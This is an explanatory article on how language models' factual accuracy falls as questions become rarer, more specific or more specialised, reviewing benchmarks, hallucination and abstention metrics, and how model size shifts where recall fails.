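# How the factual reliability of language models falls with question depth and specificity, and how to measure it

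## What question depth means and how answers are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn many facts by being trained to predict text. They mostly answer correctly about subjects that thousands of web pages cover, but are right far less often about obscure people, exact dates or the working knowledge of a profession. Their wrong answers often sound as confident as their right ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations, although they disagree about what counts as one. The decline in reliability matters because people who use a model for medicine, law or research often need the harder facts, and a good answer to an easy first question is little evidence that the next answer will be right.

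Questions about a single subject, such as influenza, can get deep quickly. Almost any adult can answer "What causes influenza?" with "a virus" and check that answer. A student might learn that neuraminidase is an enzyme that lets new virus particles break free of an infected cell. Which mutations let the virus resist oseltamivir (sold as Tamiflu) is a question for clinicians and virologists. One answer is H275Y, a change of a single amino acid in neuraminidase, and a layperson could not tell "H275Y" from a slip such as "H257Y".

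*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) is a framework that draws questions from increasingly specialised sources: Wikipedia summaries for common knowledge, the detailed sections of Wikipedia articles for textbook knowledge, clinical guidelines and professional standards for professional knowledge, and peer-reviewed papers for knowledge beyond that. Sheppert tested five commercial models on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing, with 30 questions at each depth. Depending on the model and the field, accuracy ranged from 92% to 100% on common knowledge, from 52% to 84% on textbook knowledge and from 17% to 77% on professional knowledge. Because each model got follow-up questions based on its own previous answers, these ranges are more useful for comparing depths than for comparing models.

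### Three kinds of depth

Depth is how far a question lies from widely repeated knowledge. A question can be deep because its subject is rare, because it requires a very exact detail, or because it takes specialist training to answer.

The USTC Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by a Linux user group at a Chinese university, rarely appears in text, so even the simplest question about it is deep. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes asking new models one such question for three years. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. The many subjects that appear this rarely make up the long tail.

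Specificity works differently, since even a question about a famous subject can be specific. SimpleQA, the test that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, includes a question about the exact date the American record industry's trade body certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. Underwood is a country star, but few people who write about her have any reason to mention that date, October 23, 2018.

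Depth also depends on how much training a person needs to understand the question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional and academic knowledge, gives the example of how many arteries in an adult man cross the pelvic brim into the lesser pelvis. Most people would need an anatomy course to understand this question, let alone check the answer, even though the pelvis is not an obscure subject and the answer is a small whole number.

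The three tend to rise together, which makes them easy to confuse. In Sheppert's tiers, for instance, the training and the level of detail required increase at the same time. Rarity and specificity can be separated in Li's data. For institutions and places with pages in only one to five language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 30% of questions about names and 26% of questions about founding or opening years. With sixteen or more editions, the figures were 73% and 47%. Accuracy rose much more with fame for names than for years, but the famous group has only 39 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

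*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) splits its scoring in a similar way. The prompt asks for a short overview of a subject, such as the actor Robin Williams, and three particulars, such as his birthplace. A response that fails to match the subject at all counts against the model's "breadth" of knowledge, while one that gets the subject right but a particular wrong counts against its "depth". "Depth" here is therefore close to specificity alone, which matters when comparing the paper's results with those of other studies.

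### Recall and reasoning

A question can also be hard without being deep. A mathematics olympiad problem may be too hard for most people, but it contains nearly everything needed to solve it. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates reasoning errors from missing knowledge by using reasoning items, including olympiad problems, whose premises are in the prompt. By contrast, reasoning alone cannot produce the date of a Gold certification. To separate recall from reasoning, Li screened out questions whose answers follow by rule, such as arithmetic on years.

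There is decent evidence that they are separate. Li compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, across release dates while holding size fixed. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month. Scores on SimpleQA rose by 0.03 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. The SimpleQA comparison covers only ten models, but Li's own recall questions, tested on 100 models, showed a similarly flat trend. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence. All 30 models failed 362 of its questions (4.2%), none of which were in mathematics. These included questions about the colour of the label on Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer, and the location of a gland in pigeons.

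Many questions need both knowledge and reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) sorts 24 benchmarks into knowledge-centred and reasoning-centred ones by what most of their questions demand, and treats the labels as tendencies. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) measures the two demands separately, as the number of knowledge items a question requires and the number of inference steps over them. Accuracy tends to fall as either grows. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that thinking, the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer, improves results even on simple one-step factual questions, apparently because the extra text helps recall. Questions therefore can't be sorted by whether thinking improves the result.

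### Four outcomes

Tests of recall are usually closed-book, meaning the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. Jackson and colleagues sort the answers into four outcomes. Their example question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer key gives 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. A second language model, called the judge model, compares each reply with the key.

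Other tests classify answers differently. Wei and colleagues have no category for partly correct answers, and they mark a reply wrong if it names the right footballer and then hesitantly adds a wrong one. Under one set of grading instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), vague or incomplete answers count as incorrect, but only contradictions and specific false details count as hallucinations. Sheppert's accuracy figures depend only on whether the answer contains the reference fact. With a score of 17% on professional questions, the other 83% of answers could therefore be false, admissions of ignorance, or any mixture of the two.

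Jackson and colleagues instruct the model to answer only if it is confident and tell it that abstaining is better than being wrong. The model would presumably guess more often without that instruction, so abstention rates from tests with different prompts are not directly comparable.

### The measures, on an invented example

Let c be the number of correct answers, p partly correct, w wrong and a abstentions, with N the total. In a simple hypothetical example with no partly correct answers, a model faces 100 questions in each of two tiers (groups of questions of similar depth). In the shallow tier it gets 90 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 2. In the deep tier it gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 50.

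| Measure | Formula | Shallow tier | Deep tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong-answer share | w / N | 8% | 20% |
| Abstention rate | a / N | 2% | 50% |
| Accuracy when attempted | c / (c + p + w) | 92% | 60% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | w / (p + w + a) | 80% | 29% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) / N | 82 | 10 |

From the shallow tier to the deep tier, accuracy drops by two thirds, wrong answers more than double, and the answers the model gives are much less likely to be right. Yet the conditional hallucination rate, which covers only the questions the model failed to get right, falls from 80% to 29%. The model gave false answers to eight of ten such questions in the shallow tier and to twenty of seventy in the deep tier. The rate improves because the model abstains on a much larger share of the questions it can't answer correctly, even though it gives more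 false answers.

So "reliability" needs a definition before anyone can say how fast it declines. Accuracy when attempted suits a reader deciding whether to believe an answer. The wrong-answer share suits someone worried about the volume of false statements in circulation. The conditional rate suits a developer who wants to know whether the model can detect gaps in its knowledge, but it is imprecise for shallow questions because a good model fails few of them. With eight out of ten failures, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%.

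Accuracy on its own has a different weakness, which is that it rewards guessing. Suppose the invented model guesses at the 50 deep-tier questions it had declined to answer and gets 5 right. Its accuracy rises from 30% to 35%, but its wrong-answer share rises from 20% to 65%, its conditional hallucination rate rises to 100%, and its net score falls to minus 30.

Real models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. In the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both had an accuracy of about 16%. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the questions and was right on 49.6% of the rest, while Grok 4 Fast declined 14% and was right on 18.4% of the rest. Their conditional hallucination rates were therefore roughly 19% and 83%. Abstention can also make a newer model score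 lower than an older one. In Li's test, which gives no credit for declining to answer, Claude Opus scored 73.5% in version 4.6, 67.6% in 4.7 and 61.9% in 4.8. The later versions refuse far more often, and Li attributes the lower scores mostly to those refusals rather than to lost knowledge.

Papers use the term "hallucination rate" for different fractions. Jackson and colleagues use the conditional rate in the table, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of their test, keeps that definition. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, uses an equivalent one. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead divide wrong answers by attempted answers. Wu and colleagues subtract the score from 100, so anything short of a correct answer counts. For the invented model, the conditional rate falls from 80% in the shallow tier to 29% in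 the deep one, while the *HalluLens* rate rises from 8% to 40% and Wu and colleagues' rate rises from 10% to 70%.

Several tests combine the outcomes into one score, and the scoring formula determines when guessing helps. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, takes off one point for a wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. Wei and colleagues generalize this to a penalty of k points, where a guess helps if its chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k), which is 90% for a penalty of nine. They also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempted, and acknowledge that it can still reward guessing. When no answers are partly correct, the F-score equals 2c / (N + c + w), and a further guess is expected to raise it whenever the chance of being right is more than about half the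 current score. The invented model has an F-score of 40% in the deep tier, so it would gain from guesses with barely more than a one-in-five chance of being right. Robertson and colleagues instead give an abstention one point out of a possible three.

Long answers mix true and false statements, so graders who score them claim by claim use the claim error rate, which is the number of unsupported claims divided by the number of claims they could check.

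### Depth curves

A depth curve plots one of these measures at each tier of depth. Its shape depends on the measure, as the invented example suggests and as Bang and colleagues found with models from 2024. They sorted Wikipedia pages into ten bins by how central each page is in the encyclopedia's network of links, a stand-in for how often its content appears in training data. Llama 3.1 405B refused more often on the most obscure pages and gave a larger share of correct answers on better-known ones, but its error rate among attempted answers stayed fairly level across the bins. GPT-4o seldom refused, and it made more errors on the obscure pages. A plot of only the errors among attempted answers would make depth appear to have little effect on Llama.

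Sheppert summarizes accuracy across depths in one figure, the "expected valid depth". It multiplies the accuracies at successive depths, so 80% at the first depth and 50% at the second leave 40% of the lines of questioning without an error. The expected valid depth is the sum of these running products. It ranged from 3.45 to 7.55 across models and fields whose overall accuracies lay between 73% and 87%. Because of the multiplication, an early mistake lowers the score far more than a late one.

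Researchers also have to choose how to measure depth on the horizontal axis. Li sorts questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing strength, and a question's tier depends on the weakest reference model that answers it correctly. The leading models get nearly everything right in the first two tiers. GPT-5.5 gets 67% in the sixth, and the best scores in the seventh are between 22% and 28%. Some of this decline comes from the method, because a question reaches a high tier only if weaker models fail it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the reference model for the sixth tier, which inflates its score there so much that Li leaves it out of the ranking. Page popularity avoids this circularity, but it measures how famous the subject is, not how exact a detail the question asks for.

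## How accuracy falls as the subject becomes rarer

Rarity is the easiest kind of depth to measure, because researchers can count how often a subject comes up. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 counted this in different ways, and all found that language models are right far less often about subjects that few people write or read about. The models they tested are long out of date, so the scores don't show how accurate current models are. But later work still uses the studies' questions and measures of rarity, so it has the same flaws.

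### Counting documents in the training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to a question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted those that mention both Dante and Florence. Such a document may not say where Dante was born, but earlier research had found that text mentioning two related things often states how they are related.

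The team used an entity linker, a program that matches each name to an entry in a reference database, because a plain text search would confuse the city of Florence with people of that name. They ran it over five text collections totalling 2.1 terabytes, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then ran it on the questions and answers in two standard test sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the documents that mentioned both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer.

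The counts are rough. When the team read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% contained nothing relevant. The team discarded every question with a count of zero, since a zero probably meant a linking error, so their curve has no point for facts that a model never saw.

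"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" tested two open model families, GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and BLOOM, with 560 million to 176 billion. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents in the training data to more than 55% on those with about 10,000, or about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. GPT-Neo showed the same pattern, as did both families on Natural Questions.

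To test whether questions about rare subjects are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at the people who had labelled Natural Questions, scoring one person's answers against those of four others. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. This suggests that the rare questions are not confusing or badly worded. The scores don't show whether a person could answer them from memory, because the labellers had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them.

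A retraining experiment tested causation more directly. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web text. They grouped TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), took 100 questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to those questions. Then they trained a new model on the remaining text. The new model was much less accurate than the original on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two hardly differed on questions that had few, because the original already did badly on those.

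This is good evidence that the documents themselves matter, but the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps. That makes a model somewhat worse at everything, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. The experiment also provides little evidence about the rarest subjects, because the original model had almost no accuracy to lose on them.

He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, trained T5 and Llama 2 models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact in three parts, such as "Palaeontological Museum, Munich", "architect", "Leonhard Romeis". Each fact appears only once in their dataset, and they gave each model extra training on the facts it was getting wrong. Models of every size still learned facts about common entities better than facts about rare ones, so repetition of the exact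 fact can't be the whole explanation. Other facts about the same subject probably help, whether they come from Wikidata or from the models' earlier training.

### PopQA and the relation in the question

Counting documents requires access to the training data, which most leading developers keep private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) instead used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page, which anyone can look up.

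They also wrote a new test, PopQA, because sets such as Natural Questions mostly concern well-known subjects. They made its roughly 14,000 questions by putting Wikidata facts into templates for 16 relations, such as "Who was the director of [subject]?" A random sample of Wikidata would have contained very few popular subjects, so they favoured popular ones. They included each fact with probability (6 + ln f) / 8, limited to between 0 and 1, where f is how often the subject's names appear in a sample of web text. They capped each relation at 2,000 questions. A model's overall PopQA score therefore depends on this mix and is not an average over everything in Wikidata.

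Mallen and colleagues tested ten models closed-book: four OPT models, four GPT-Neo models and two versions of GPT-3. They counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer. GPT-3 scored 35% overall and the largest GPT-Neo model 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the stronger GPT-3 version scored 19%, and GPT-Neo models with 20 billion and 6 billion parameters scored 16% and 15%. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for that GPT-3 version and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model, presumably because a weak model gets few questions right even about famous subjects.

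Accuracy also depended heavily on the relation. It rose with page views for questions about film directors, but for "In what country is [subject]?" it was high throughout and showed no trend, since a place's name often reveals its country. For relations with few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as red for a colour. In EntityQuestions, an older test that the team also used, some questions contain the answer, such as one asking for the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, where the accepted answer is Marseille. Correct guesses like these raise scores on obscure subjects, so a curve that combines all relations can understate how much recall declines.

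Some wrong answers about rare subjects occur because the name in the question is ambiguous. The PopQA question "In what country is Pierre?" refers to the capital of South Dakota, but GPT-3 answered France. Obscure subjects are probably more likely to share a name with something better known.

### Popular, middling and rare entities

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 18,171 questions. They built the questions from the film database IMDb, the book site Goodreads, two academic databases and DBpedia, which holds facts extracted from Wikipedia. They told the models to answer "unsure" when they didn't know.

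To define rarity, "Head-to-Tail" ranks entities of each type by popularity and divides them into three groups with equal total popularity. In its worked example, twelve entities have scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and eight 1s, which add up to 24. Each group must therefore total 8, so the top entity is the "head", the next three are the "torso" and the last eight are the "tail". Real data are much more lopsided. Among IMDb titles, 767 are in the head and more than 7.5 million, or 99.94%, are in the tail.

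The table gives the results for two models over all fields. "Wrong" includes partly incorrect answers, and the last column follows from the others.

| Model | Group | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Unsure or no answer | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.3% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 54% |
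| Llama 2 70B | Head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | Torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 29% |
| Llama 2 70B | Tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.4% | 14% |

Both models lost more than half their accuracy between head and tail. GPT-4 abstained much more often on rare entities, so it gave fewer wrong answers about them, and its conditional hallucination rate fell from 39% to 20%. Llama 2 abstained about equally often in all three groups. Its share of wrong answers rose, and its conditional hallucination rate went from 36% to 41%.

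The decline also varied by field. GPT-4's accuracy on films barely changed from head (59.3%) to torso (55.0%), then fell to 10.9% in the tail. On books it was 22.8% in the head, 24.3% in the torso and 16.9% in the tail. "Head" entities are popular only relative to others of their type, and accuracy on academic subjects was just 15.8% even in the head, probably because leading scholars are less well known than film stars.

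Sun and colleagues then sorted the DBpedia questions by the popularity of the relation instead of the entity, counting how many DBpedia facts use each relation. This had a much weaker effect on accuracy. GPT-4 scored 42.9% on the common relations and 36.8% on the rare ones, while its gap between popular and rare entities on the same questions was 20 points. Thirteen of the 16 models did better on the common relations, but none by more than about six points. ChatGPT did better on the rare relations, scoring 22.3% compared with 18.6% on the common ones.

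The relation comparison is imprecise, since only 522 of the 9,132 questions used common relations. It is also confounded. Sun and colleagues point out that databases often record unusual relations only for famous entities, whose facts are plentiful in training text, and that a relation's name usually makes its meaning clear even when the relation is rare. This is compatible with PopQA, where relations differed partly in how easily a model could guess the answer. The relation between a book and its author, for example, is common, but its answers are hard to guess.

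### What each measure of rarity captures

Counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer comes closest to measuring what a model could have learned. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either one on its own no longer predicted accuracy.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with cleaner counts. They trained small models on English Wikipedia after labelling its mentions of entities, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. On PopQA, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than the number that mention the subject, the number that mention the answer, or the page views of either. The pattern also held for models that other groups had trained on broader text.

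A count of pairs combines rarity with specificity. The question about Carrie Underwood's Gold certification would count as deep by that measure but shallow by page views. Researchers who want to study fame separately from detail may therefore prefer page views, even though page views predict accuracy less well.

When a model's training data is private, an open text collection is a reasonable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared their five collections using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For TriviaQA questions, the correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

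Page views measure how often people read about a subject, which can differ from how often it appears in a model's training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared the two for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They counted how often each name appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) used to train OLMo, an open model family. The rank correlation between these counts and page views averaged 0.76 overall but only 0.10 among the 1,000 rarest entities. For rare places it was slightly negative.

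Both averages may be distorted by how the entities were sampled and counted. For each type, Mozafari and colleagues kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most common of 5,000 sampled entities. Leaving out the middle tends to raise the overall correlation, and looking only at a narrow range of rare entities tends to lower it. Their counts also rely on matching names, although they used GPT-4.1 to filter out ambiguous ones. Name matching could be very noisy in tests by Gottesman and colleagues, where only 27% of the passages retrieved with one method were about the right entity. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors in the counts. Still, page views look much better at separating famous subjects from obscure ones than at ranking the obscure ones.

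Many subjects have no page views because they have no Wikipedia article. For *LLMpedia* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles. Wikipedia covered only 567 of the subjects in a random sample of 1,000. A web search found usable evidence on 311 of the other 433, which means many of them are real.

Researchers can also count the facts that a database such as Wikidata or DBpedia holds about a subject. The count measures how much editors and automated imports have recorded, which varies with the type of subject. It also produces a less extreme tail. When Sun and colleagues counted facts in DBpedia, 83% of entities fell in the tail, compared with 99.94% of titles when they counted votes on IMDb.

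Votes can also mislead in other ways. Sun and colleagues scored people in film by the votes for the titles they are known for, so anyone known for *The Matrix* counts as popular. One question about the most popular tenth of the film head asks for the death year of Debbi Datz-Pyle, who is known for *The Matrix* but is hardly famous herself. GPT-4 replied "unknown". Such problems may help explain why GPT-4 scored only 46% on the most popular tenth of the head across all fields.

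Citation counts are a natural measure of rarity for research papers, most of which have no Wikipedia page. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) uses them in a law that relates accuracy to both model size and topic frequency. But citation counts don't measure how much the citing papers discuss a work. Thousands of papers may cite a statistical method, for example, and each give it only half a sentence.

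### Where the long tail begins

Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, a test of how well models turn database facts into sentences, note that "long-tail entity" has no widely accepted definition. They set their own threshold separately for each category, such as artists, because some categories have far more recorded facts than others. *KARLA* (2026), which connects models to a knowledge base, instead uses a fixed number of page views to select 1,399 long-tail entities from PopQA. The definitions in use have little in common:

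| Source | Measure | What counts as rare or long-tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Documents with both question and answer entities | Fewer than 100 |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Passages with both subject and answer | 1 to 100 |
| *KARLA* | Weekly Wikipedia page views | Fewer than 100 |
| Sun and colleagues | Votes, ratings, citations, works or database facts | The entities that make up the last third of total popularity |
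| Draetta and colleagues | Wikidata statements | Below the top 20% of entities, with a Wikipedia page in only one of three languages |
| He and colleagues | Occurrences in Wikidata | The rarest 15% |

The number of entities keeps growing as popularity falls, roughly following a power law, so the tail has no natural starting point and any threshold is a choice. The tail is 99.94% of IMDb titles under one definition and 15% of entities under another. More than 4 million of the 10.5 million entities in He and colleagues' data occur only once or twice, so their 15% tail includes some of these and leaves out others that are just as rare.

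Accuracy "on the long tail" may refer to very different questions in two different papers. Plotting accuracy across the whole range of a stated measure of rarity makes results easier to compare, and it avoids a cutoff that suits one model but not another.

### What has changed in newer models

Gottesman and colleagues tested two small models on PopQA, Pythia-1.4B from 2023 and SmolLM-1.7B from 2025. Pythia got 8.7% of all questions right, and 67% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. SmolLM got 14.9% and 73%. Both scores rose by about six points, so the gap between them stayed at about 58 points. The models had to complete sentences in these tests, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original PopQA results.

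Larger, more recent models have been evaluated on similar but not identical tests, so their scores can't be compared directly with older ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) sorts entities by popularity into head, torso and tail, and scores long answers about them from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on head entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on tail entities. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models' recall was often more than 25 percentage points higher for popular facts than for rare ones, although the share of facts they had stored differed by only a few points.

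Accuracy on rare subjects can still be high. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes a set of long-tail questions, such as how many goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81.4% correctly, and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.7% correctly in a single trial. The set appears to be small, since 89.7% would fit 35 correct answers out of 39. It has no matching questions about popular subjects, so it can't show how much accuracy falls as subjects become rarer.

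These results suggest that accuracy has risen for both common and rare subjects, but a large gap remains. In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy was 21 points lower on tail subjects than on head subjects, and newer tests show gaps of roughly that size in much stronger models. The tests differ in their questions and scoring, which could easily hide a modest narrowing of the gap.

The decline can almost disappear when a model chooses which facts to give. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to list everything they knew about a subject and checked the lists against Wikipedia and other web pages. It measured precision, the share of listed facts that the sources support, and recall, the share of facts in the sources that the model listed. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 0.387 for the most popular subjects to 0.242 for the least popular, ranked by number of Wikidata statements, while its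 precision hardly changed.

According to the prompt, a less popular subject may need only five or ten facts, and the model should return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. A model can therefore keep its precision steady by listing only the facts it is most likely to get right. It can't do this on PopQA, where each question is about one particular fact. The sample also leaves out the most obscure subjects, because each subject needed a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements.

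## How model size moves the point where recall fails

Newer models do better on rare subjects partly because many of them are larger. Early evidence came from the BLOOM models, which were trained on the same text and differed mainly in size. Their accuracy on questions about rare subjects rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their parameter count. Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison to dozens of models from many developers. In one, models provide scholarly references on broad and narrow topics. The other sorts short factual questions by which models can answer them. In both, larger models recall rarer facts, but recall can differ a lot between models of the same size.

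### Ten references on each of 24 topics

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models and model variants for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics form six groups of four, each narrowing from a whole field to a small part of it. The researchers measured a topic's rarity by the number of papers and other works on it in the open catalogue OpenAlex. The education group, for example, runs from education (5.9 million works) through girls' education (72,000) and school dropout (19,000) to school dropout prevention in rural areas (32).

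An automated service called SourceVerify looked for each reference in catalogues such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar and compared the details. Each detail scores 1 for a match, 0.5 or 0.75 for a partial match, 0 if unconfirmed and −1 if contradicted. The reference's authenticity is the weighted average of these scores, or zero if the average is negative. The title and any identifier, such as a DOI, each have a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal 0.15 each. Details that the model left out don't count. A second language model, Kimi K2, then rated the reference's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0. The reference's quality is its authenticity times its relevance.

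Suppose a model cites a paper with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year, and no identifier. The citation's authenticity is (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.60. If the paper is only partly relevant, the citation's quality is 0.30.

Smith co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, so his four co-authors checked it without him by rating 288 references themselves. Its results matched 94.4% of their ratings, and it never passed a fabricated reference. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper that the model had cited with at least one wrong detail.

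### One curve for size and rarity

Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The models came from four families and had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the model's size and S is the number of works on the topic. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5.

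The paper defines P as the parameter count without giving a unit, but the coefficients make sense only if P is in billions. If P were the plain number of parameters, the predicted quality for a one-billion-parameter model would be above 0.999 even on the rarest topic, whereas Llama 3.2 1B averaged 0.08.

The table shows what the formula gives for three sizes.

| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural electrification (9,400) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | Works needed for quality 0.5 |
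|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.04 | about 240 million |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.15 | about 220,000 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.35 | about 800 |

The last column is one way to define the point where recall fails. At 8 billion parameters, no topic is common enough for quality to reach 0.5, since even "energy", the broadest, has only 8.6 million works. At 70 billion, quality reaches 0.5 for broad fields such as political science, and at 405 billion, it does so for topics as narrow as mini-grid electrification. According to the formula, doubling a model's size helps as much as making the topic about nine times more common, and a tenfold increase in size helps as much as making it about 1,650 times more common.

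These figures describe an average model of each size, and individual models can differ widely from them. The curve explains about 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic, with size accounting for 42% and rarity for another 18%. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.61 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.45, although they have the same developer and size. Llama 3.1 70B reached that average even though 15 of the 24 topics have fewer than 220,000 works, so its halfway point must be much lower than the curve's. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same as Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a quarter of its size.

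Within a single model family, size explains 74% to 94% of the variance, but these fits use the average scores of only three to six models, which removes all the variation between topics. One of the sizes is also doubtful, because the study lists Mistral Medium 3.1 at 250 billion parameters, while Li treats it as a proprietary model of unknown size.

### Why facts might interfere with each other

The form of the curve comes from an idea called superposition. If a network represents each fact as a direction in an N-dimensional space, and there are more facts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap. When the network reads out one fact, it also picks up a little of the others. For random directions, the typical overlap between two facts is about 1/√N, which is 0.02 with 2,500 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000.

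This overlap acts as background noise. The signal is how strongly the network has stored the fact, and it grows with the number of times the fact appears in the training text. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise. A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less noise, so it can recall rarer facts, which have weaker signals.

To get from this idea to the formula, Smith and colleagues assume three power laws. The number of usable dimensions grows as a power of model size, the signal as a power of a fact's frequency, and the frequency of a topic's facts as a power of the number of works on it. Taking logarithms turns a product of powers into a sum, so the formula adds terms in log P and log S. The team then uses a logistic function to keep quality between 0 and 1, a choice made for convenience that doesn't follow from the theory.

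Earlier measurements on four open model families found that overlaps shrink as the network gets wider, in the way this account predicts. The reference experiment is weak evidence for the account. Its data can't test the three power laws separately, because the coefficients reflect only their combined effect. A linear fit in log P and log S also explains 57% of the variance, almost as much as the S-shaped curve.

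The account also simplifies the noise. The theory works only if few facts are active at once. If a million were active in 10,000 dimensions, their overlaps would typically add up to about ten times the strength of a single fact, and the model could recall almost nothing.

Other explanations fit the data too. Li describes model size as storage space, with room for roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In this account, a model stores common facts first and rarer ones as space allows, so larger models would recall rarer facts even without interference. To distinguish this account from the interference account, researchers would probably have to train models of different sizes on text in which they control how often each fact appears, then examine the models' internals.

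### Floor, ramp and ceiling

The curve has a floor where nearly everything is wrong, a ramp where quality climbs, and a ceiling where it levels off.

Where recall is at its lowest, models fill in templates. Only 22 of the 215 references Llama 3.2 1B gave were verifiable. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

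On the ramp, models often recall real papers but get some details wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, 30% of references were fully verified and 42% were not verified at all. The figures were 63% and 18% for the 70B version, and 72% and 13% for the 405B version. Most of the rest were partial matches, which are hard to interpret because each could be a garbled memory of a real paper or a made-up reference that happens to resemble one.

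Smith and colleagues used citation counts, which play no part in the curve, to check whether larger models recall more obscure papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Across ten models, the median tended to fall as model size rose. Some of this fall may come from the mix of topics, because larger models get more papers right on narrow topics, where papers probably have fewer citations.

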